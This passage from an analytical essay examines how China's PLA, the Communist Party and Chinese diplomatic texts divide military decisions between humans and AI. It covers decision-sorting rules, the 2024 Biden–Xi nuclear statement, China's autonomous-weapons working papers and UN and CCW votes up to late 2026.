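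The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful if every battery runs the same software. A shared fault might cause no trouble for weeks and then make five batteries fire within ten minutes. The adversary would probably conclude that the capital had ordered the five shots along the coast.

Leaders can also lose control of a decision without delegating it. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that AI at the strategic level involves more than who controls the button, because AI is embedded at many points in human-machine systems. One program might classify a radar contact, another estimate the pilot's intention and a third select which reports reach the capital. Leaders would still make the final choice, but errors from all three programs could influence it. A rule that reserves strategic decisions for humans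 does not cover the lower-level programs that supply the information for those decisions.

### Whether AI centralises or disperses command

Sorting decisions by level also depends on the levels staying separate. Dong Jianmin's February 2019 article forecast human-machine collaborative decision-making. According to Iida, Dong also argued in it that the traditional vertical chain, from high command down to units in the field, would be too slow to remain viable.

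Dong's complaint is compatible with two opposite reforms. An army can shorten a slow chain of command by letting the battery decide, which disperses command, or by connecting the battery directly to the capital and bypassing the headquarters in between, which centralises it. Iida's summary does not show which Dong preferred.

Jia and Wang expected dispersal, at least among fighting units. In their account, older armies had a tree structure built around command centres. Information technology turned the tree into a network, but some points still matter far more than others. An aircraft carrier, for example, combines sensors, a command post and weapons, so its loss could cripple a fleet. A swarm of cheap drones can share those functions, and if some are lost, similar ones take over.

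They limited this change to the campaign and tactical levels. A great power would still depend on command centres, airfields and large radars, because AI cannot eliminate distance or a long-range radar's need for power. "Decentralised" also describes how the units connect, not who has authority over them, so a swarm with no lead drone could still need one general's permission to act. Jia and Wang noted in 2020 that an autonomous swarm still needed decisions from people in a crewed unit.

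Rosario Simonetti, an Italian army officer, and Paolo Tripodi raise the opposite fear in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (2020), published in an American military journal. They expect automation to speed up observing, orienting and acting, while decisions move further towards the top. Leaders who can see a distant battle in real time may want to run it themselves. Simonetti and Tripodi compare this to a commander changing from a coach who guides subordinates into a chess player who moves the pieces.

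Simonetti and Tripodi take their examples from American wars. During the 2003 advance into Iraq, the whole chain of command watched the 1st Marine Division from afar, and its commander had freedom of action only because his superiors chose to allow it. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often had to approve targets even when a squad or platoon carried out the attack. Simonetti and Tripodi think the operational, or campaign, level could disappear or be bypassed. Leaders might also see an adviser program as an all-seeing oracle, and it might displace their experienced staff.

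Both predictions can be right about the same network, because the links that let drones coordinate also let a president watch one of them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the links survive. The Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan faced enemies who could do little to disrupt their communications. In a war between China and the United States, heavy jamming could isolate a battery within minutes and leave it to act on its earlier orders. Authority might move from the capital to the battery and back in one night, with the general in charge in neither case.

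Intervening directly could have helped in the case at the port, because leaders who knew about the secret offer and could see the aircraft would have had good reason to stop the shot. But without the intelligence officer, whom a direct link would bypass, they might not have recognised the aircraft as a regular patrol. They could also supervise only a few encounters. Thirty in an hour, at two minutes each, would take up all their time.

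Jia and Wang also raised the more extreme possibility that, in the long run, surviving drone swarms might fight on without support after the rest of their side's military system had collapsed. The swarms could attack what was left on the enemy's side, including civilian infrastructure, and the threat of this retaliation would help deter war. Jia and Wang cautioned that ethics and the danger of escalation might rule out such a force. If an army did build one, small tactical units would carry out a strategic decision that leaders would have had to make before the war, with nobody left to confirm it.

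### From one shot to nuclear danger

Jia and Wang nevertheless concluded that AI would have little effect on nuclear stability. They argued that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened missile silos, would struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels or every missile submarine in the ocean, and could not intercept warheads in the later stages of flight. Each great power could therefore still retaliate after a first strike, so neither would gain by striking first. Neither would need to launch its missiles on warning alone, so leaders would still have time to decide.

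Later Chinese academics were more worried. Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American military AI makes pre-emptive nuclear strikes and crisis escalation more likely. They blame the United States and recommend that China strengthen its own intelligentized forces, so their article is partly advocacy. Qi holds both countries responsible and thinks AI could help the stronger side find and attack the weaker side's nuclear forces, which might tempt the weaker side to use those forces before losing them.

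The two views differ partly because Jia and Wang asked mainly whether the weapons would survive, while a frightened government acts on whether it believes they will. The aircraft at the port could also create nuclear danger without threatening any silos. Its loss might start a conventional war in which one side attacked a radar or communications link that also served the other's nuclear forces.

Jia and Wang conceded this risk of entanglement between conventional and nuclear forces. They quoted an example from Zhao Tong and Li Bin, in which the United States sends underwater drones to threaten China's attack submarines. The same drones could threaten its missile submarines, so China might fear for its nuclear deterrent and respond forcefully. The United States might read that response as a provocation. A drone's choice of which submarine to follow would be tactical for the United States but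 strategic for China.

Some PLA thinkers are more hopeful about controlling escalation. According to Howard Wang and Dotson, Li Minghai's idea of an "algorithm game" is part of a discussion of how AI would help the PLA achieve "war control", keeping a conflict within the bounds it wants. Better forecasts of an opponent's reactions might well prevent some mistakes. However, they would help only if they reached whoever sets the battery's rules, and the opponent's software might make decisions its leaders had not foreseen.

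After a shot like the one at the port, each government would need to find out quickly what had happened. Qi proposes a channel used only to check whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, leaving blame for later. The two sides would exchange facts such as the time, the area affected and the steps taken to contain the problem. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two militaries' existing agreement to consult on maritime safety.

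There is a political opening for such talks. The Chinese and American leaders agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. But a government that had ordered the shot could also call it a malfunction. A claim of malfunction would be more convincing if the adversary could see the coastal batteries shut down their radars.

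### Sorting by consequence, reversibility or time

An army could instead sort decisions by how much harm a mistake might do, by whether anyone can undo the action, or by how much time there is to decide. Applied strictly, each rule sorts the decisions differently.

| Decision | By level | By consequence | By reversibility | By available time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot at one of eight fast missiles | Machine | Machine | Human | Machine |
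| Shoot down a reconnaissance aircraft in a crisis | Machine, unless someone applies an exception | Human | Human | Human |
| Disconnect a server during a fast network attack | Machine | Machine, unless something vital depends on the server | Machine | Machine |
| Retaliate on warning of a nuclear attack | Human | Human | Human | Machine, if only minutes remain |

Sorting decisions by reversibility works well for the server but would require a person to approve shots that nobody has time to approve. Sorting them by available time works well except that it would let a machine decide to start a nuclear exchange. Sorting them by consequence gives the most sensible answers, but someone has to predict the consequences. Sisson defines risk as probability multiplied by seriousness and observes that no widely accepted method exists for estimating the probability of an AI-powered military crisis.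 Planning for the worst possible outcome avoids the need for that estimate, but almost any shot in a crisis would then count as high-consequence because it could conceivably lead to war.

A combined rule would work better. It would let a machine fire only if no person could decide in time and the most likely mistake would kill few people or none. Machines would then decide in the cases of the missiles and the server, and humans would decide in those of the aircraft and nuclear retaliation. People would sometimes decide too late, but this would be less dangerous in the nuclear case if Jia and Wang are right that a country's forces would survive to retaliate.

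Several Chinese authors have proposed rules that do not depend on level. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also replied to Sisson, would set human control by function. Sun's rule would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. Humans could gradually move out of the loop for some reconnaissance and logistics systems, provided that people could verify and trace what the systems did. The rule would cover the battery at the port, but an officer with a three-second veto might satisfy it. It may also be too permissive about reconnaissance, because the underwater drones in Zhao and Li's example could cause a crisis without firing.

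Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, comes closer to a rule based on consequences. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* quotes her proposal that countries limit the damage from strikes with AI-enabled weapons, both to protect bystanders and to avoid escalation. An army can apply this in advance by choosing a smaller warhead or a remote target area. But physical damage is a poor guide to political damage. A missile that destroyed only the reconnaissance aircraft, far out over the sea, could start a war without doing any collateral harm.

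The South China Morning Post reported that Fu and the retired American general John Allen also led unofficial talks that covered targets AI weapons should never attack. A list of forbidden targets is easier to check than a forecast of consequences. If the list included crewed aircraft outside wartime, it would protect the patrol as long as the software could recognise a crewed aircraft.

A diplomat and an academic made these proposals while seeking rules that China and the United States might share, and the proposals do not establish how the PLA sorts its own decisions. Li Zhe and colleagues, the engineers who divided authority by uncertainty, were closer to the design of military systems. On 11 March 2026, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin took a line broadly similar to Sun's, warning that giving algorithms power over life and death erodes ethical restraint and responsibility in war.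 Jiang mentioned no level of command, so the warning would cover a battery as well as a headquarters. However, Jiang was criticising American practice and set no rule for the PLA.

### Why levels still matter for responsibility

Sorting decisions by level establishes who answers for the result, which the other rules leave open. A rule that sorts decisions by consequence might require a human to approve the shot at the aircraft without specifying which human. When decisions are sorted by level, each commander has defined forces, powers and superiors. Investigators at the port could ask whether the general had authority to widen the firing rules, whether the battery commander applied them correctly, and why the leaders had not ordered extra caution during the talks.

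An army could therefore use a decision's consequences and the time available to determine whether a human must make it, and the level of command to determine which human. Firing on an unidentified aircraft in a crisis would need human approval because of what a mistake could cause. The battery commander would pass the decision to the general, whose staff could recognise the patrol, and the general would call the capital before firing on a crewed aircraft. Thirty-four minutes should be enough for both calls. The battery commander could leave the eight missiles to the software, but would be accountable for the limits it worked under.

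This arrangement is harder to maintain when leaders can watch any engagement and intervene. If the leaders saw the aircraft on a screen and did nothing, the general might reasonably have taken their silence for consent, while they assumed that the general was in charge. The regulations could make leaders responsible for any engagement they take over and keep the general responsible until then. But such a rule would be difficult to enforce against the leaders, because they have the power to rewrite it.

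## Decisions that the Party and the state keep for humans

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, and the Party's rules already determine who may give orders to PLA units. A theorist's plan for dividing decisions between officers and software can take effect only if it fits those rules or the Party changes them. In a series of documents since 2021, the Chinese government has also told other countries which decisions it thinks people should keep.

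### The chairman and the committees

The Party calls its control of the PLA "absolute leadership" (绝对领导). The CMC works under a "chairman responsibility system" (主席负责制), which gives its chairman, Xi, the final decision and final responsibility for its work. The state constitution has contained this rule since 1982, and the Party added it to its own constitution in 2017. Formally, the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on war and peace, but it follows the Party leadership.

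Lower down, the Party requires collective decisions. In units from the battalion upwards, a Party committee discusses and decides important questions. The commander carries out the decisions on military matters, and the political commissar, an officer of equal standing, carries out those on political work. A company, the unit closest in size to a missile battery, has a Party branch and a political instructor instead of a committee and a commissar. In an emergency, the commander and commissar may act without the committee, but they must report to it afterwards.

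If the air-defence example were set in China, the Party committee would settle the main lines of the defence. The general would apply them and could not decide alone how to divide the 24 launchers. A Chinese writer who says "the commander" should keep campaign decisions is therefore simplifying, because those decisions formally belong to the committee.

### Whether a machine can hold authority in this system

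The Party wrote these rules for people, and how they apply to software is mostly inference. The published summaries of Yuan and colleagues' scheme and of Li Minghai's forecast mention neither Party committees nor commissars.

Letting a machine decide when to fire a single shot is probably compatible with the rules. An officer now fires under a plan that others have approved, without a committee vote on each missile. A committee could approve a set of automatic firing rules in the same way. But the Party selects and trains the officer and can punish disobedience, whereas with software it would have to supervise the engineers, the data and the firing rules.

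Campaign decisions are harder to make by committee. If nine members each speak for four minutes, the discussion takes 36 minutes, and the software may recommend moving launchers sooner than that. The committee could set limits beforehand, such as moving no more than two launchers at a time, or the commander and the commissar could use their emergency powers. But the commissar is supposed to be a check on the commander. If both rely on the same program's picture of the battle, the commissar is less likely to notice when the commander has misread it.

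Li Minghai's forecast that machines will make strategic decisions without humans directly contradicts the rule of chairman responsibility. To allow this, the Party would have to rewrite the rule or treat the machine's choice as the chairman's own. Neither seems likely, even if the machine made very good decisions.

The Party also has a reason to want automation, because a program cannot defect or join a conspiracy. Leaders who distrust their officers might prefer software that applies Beijing's rules exactly. That would favour automating the batteries while keeping tight control at the top. But an opaque program can still do something nobody ordered, and a disloyal engineer could alter it.

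Pollpeter and Kerrigan suggest that widespread use of AI could reduce the effect of political indoctrination and human will, which the PLA has traditionally counted among its advantages. An army that depends less on soldiers' conviction may need its political officers less, or need them for different work.

They also found that none of the 52 articles they examined proposed using AI to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps such as the "five incapables". This is surprising, since a program that judges situations well would seem an obvious remedy. Perhaps the writers were reluctant to suggest in a Party newspaper that machines should replace the judgement of officers the Party had chosen.

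### The nuclear statement of November 2024

When Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. He also said the agreement did not come from fear that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

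The Lima statement covers the leader's decision but not the programs that inform it, which is the gap Qi pointed out. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 had promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. The Lima statement does not include this commitment, so a leader who retaliated because a faulty program reported 50 incoming missiles would not have violated it.

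It also does not settle whether a standing order counts as a human decision. In peacetime, leaders might order a system to launch missiles if it detects that the capital has been destroyed. They would have made that decision in advance, and no human would be making it at the time of launch.

China probably gave up little by agreeing to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper, describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission (CMC). It also repeats China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that plans to retaliate only after absorbing an attack has less need for a machine to decide quickly. However, the white paper also lists early warning and rapid response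 among the nuclear capabilities China is improving, and those could create pressure to decide before the enemy's warheads land.

Beyond nuclear use, Biden and Xi agreed only that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The statement therefore does not reserve decisions about missile defence, swarms or conventional campaign planning for humans. It overlaps with the 2019 scheme of Yuan and colleagues only on weapons that can cause mass casualties.

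### From the 2021 position paper to the 2025 white paper

China had set out a broader position three years before Lima. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for three kinds of human role:

- **Control:** "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control.
- **Suspension:** countries must try to ensure that humans can suspend these weapons at any time.
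- **Responsibility:** humans remain the final subject of responsibility, with procedures to hold them accountable.

The ministry did not define "relevant" or "control", and it addressed the demands to all countries without describing any Chinese rule that already met them. The demand for suspension is the most concrete, because an engineer can test whether a stop button works. It is also the hardest to meet in combat, because a missile built to accept no signals after launch, so that the enemy cannot jam it, cannot receive an order to turn back.

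The demand for suspension at any time later became less prominent. In April 2025 the ministry sent the UN a document on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), which repeats human control and final responsibility but omits that demand. It promotes a "people-centered approach" and leaves each country to set its own laws according to its national conditions. The ministry also proposed testing systems according to their risk. That could support graded control, looser for a drone that carries supplies than for one that carries a bomb, although the document does not mention levels of command.

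The white paper of November 2025 keeps the same two demands in its section on military AI and likewise omits suspension. It repeats the doctrine that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of wars, and adds that the purpose of keeping weapons under human control is to prevent unauthorised actions. Foreign readers will probably take this as a promise about safety. For a Party that insists on absolute leadership, an unauthorised action is also a political failure, and this sentence may be the closest the public documents come to connecting safety with political control.

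### Five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

The most detailed of China's texts is its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). China submitted it to the expert group that discusses such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It divides autonomous weapons into an unacceptable class, which countries should prohibit, and an acceptable class, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

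1. **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control during the entire task.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

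China proposed banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. If each characteristic is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the ban would cover one. Some of the other 31 are unlikely in practice, but several describe weapons that PLA writers have discussed.

| Lethal weapon | No human control during the task | Nobody can stop it | Indiscriminate | Evolves | Under the proposed ban? |
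|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence battery on automatic, with an officer at the switch | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swarm that attacks listed targets in radio silence | Arguably | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sea mine with no remote control | Yes | Yes | Largely | No | No |
| Swarm that retrains itself, attacks anyone and ignores recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other treaties restrict sea mines, and China might class them as automatic rather than autonomous. The comparison still shows how much the ban would leave out. A weapon could drift unattended and sink whatever touches it, yet fall outside the ban because it does not learn. Few commanders would want the weapon in the last row, because it would threaten their own side as well as the enemy.

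Weapons in the acceptable class may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and humans must be able to suspend them at any time. An air-defence battery could meet that test even if its officer has no time to veto a particular shot, because the officer can switch the battery off between shots. The radio-silent swarm fits neither class, because it lacks two of the characteristics that the ban requires and nobody can suspend it. China did not explain how countries should treat such weapons.

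The paper's reasoning favours tactical autonomy in other ways. The paper divides the "killing chain" into links that include the four steps of the OODA loop. China argued that autonomy at some of these steps does not necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defence. It also wanted the expert group to distinguish defensive autonomous weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people. Missile defence, which Yuan and colleagues would give to machines, is defensive and aimed at equipment, which puts it in the more acceptable category each time.

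Under the paper, drones that only gather intelligence raise no humanitarian concern, however autonomous they are. That may be right about civilian casualties, but it leaves out the risk of escalation, which Zhao Tong and Li Bin illustrate with underwater drones.

Seven European countries, including Finland, France and Germany, proposed a wider ban the same year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ban would cover such weapons even if they were not indiscriminate and did not learn by themselves. The radio-silent swarm might also fall outside this ban if a commander's approval of the target list counts as control, but the dispute would be about that approval rather than whether the swarm evolves.

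*China's position on autonomous weapons* includes the criticism that China's definition sets an extremely high threshold for regulation, and reports interviews in which Chinese delegates denied that the definition was narrow. The delegates expected rapid progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in the United States. Progress since 2022 makes their point about learning machines more plausible, but it does not remove the objection that a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition.

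### Summits, votes and talks up to December 2026

China has endorsed general language on military AI more readily than specific rules. At the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, it endorsed a broad call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

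China may have refused because it disliked the forum. In its white paper, the State Council Information Office rejects rules drawn up by "certain country blocs" and wants the UN to lead. The refusals do not prove that China objects to human control, since it accepted the nuclear statement two months after Seoul.

China has been cautious at the UN as well. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. China was among the 15 countries that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee passed two resolutions on military AI, one of them on its use in the command of nuclear weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, names the United States and Russia as the notable opponents.

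On 29 October 2026 the same committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. China did not, but that does not necessarily mean it has promised to sign a treaty.

Those negotiations would take place under the 1980 Convention, whose members decide by consensus. In a *Working paper* (2025) for the members' meeting that November, China called the Convention a crucial platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations" about autonomous weapons. This wording falls well short of asking for a treaty. China risks little by supporting the Convention, because it can block any text, like every other member.

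The Convention's members made some progress in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). China, as a member, presumably at least let the text pass. At the review conference in November, however, the members settled on a softened agreement to continue talks for two more years, with the aim of developing regulations by 2028 (Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). CNA (2026), a Singaporean broadcaster, reported under the same headline that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. Both outlets blame Russian opposition, and CNA also blames American opposition, so China benefits from the delay without having to cause it.

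The two governments have talked to each other less often. American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before the Lima statement. They agreed to an AI dialogue in May 2026, but the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was still urging them that July to discuss AI in warfare, as Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*. In a general AI dialogue, commercial models and export controls may take up time that could go to military command.

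### Which commitments bind the PLA

| Commitment | Decisions it covers | Legal force | Whether another country could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman responsibility and Party committee rules | All important PLA decisions | Binding inside China | Hardly, and the Party can change them |
| 2021 position paper | Use of "relevant weapon systems" | None | Not without access to the weapons |
| 2022 working paper | Weapons with all five characteristics | None unless it becomes a treaty | Partly, by testing captured weapons |
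| 2024 Biden–Xi statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None, a political promise | No |
| 2025 white paper | Use of "relevant weapons systems" | None | Not without access to the weapons |

China is bound by the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and countries to review new weapons. The protocol places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording implies that people make these decisions, but it does not specify how closely they must supervise each shot. A commander who sets firing rules for a battery could claim to have planned its attacks.

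Verification is difficult even if both sides are honest. Inspectors could visit a battery in peacetime and watch an officer approve every simulated shot. They would learn little about how it would operate in a war, because changing one software setting can leave the officer with only a veto or with no say. China is also reluctant to open its forces. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more transparency about the nuclear arsenal. In the white paper, China treats openness about intentions and policies as the most useful kind, but inspectors cannot measure intentions.

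Most positions in the PLA's debate are consistent with these promises. Yuan and colleagues' scheme, in which machines command air-defence systems, is compatible with all of them if officers can switch those systems off. Xu Li goes further than any of the documents by demanding that commanders at every level decide personally. Zhao and Su describe unmanned weapons that attack without control from the rear. Unless someone can recall them, these weapons conflict with the 2021 call for systems that can be suspended at any time, but China's proposed ban would not cover them.

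Li Minghai's forecast conflicts with the Lima statement only on nuclear weapons. None of China's international documents expressly requires that a human decide whether to start a conventional war. The 2021 position paper opposes using military AI as a tool to start a war, but that objection is to aggression and would apply even if a person gave the order. Inside China, the decision to start a war stays with a person because the Party's rules give it to the chairman.
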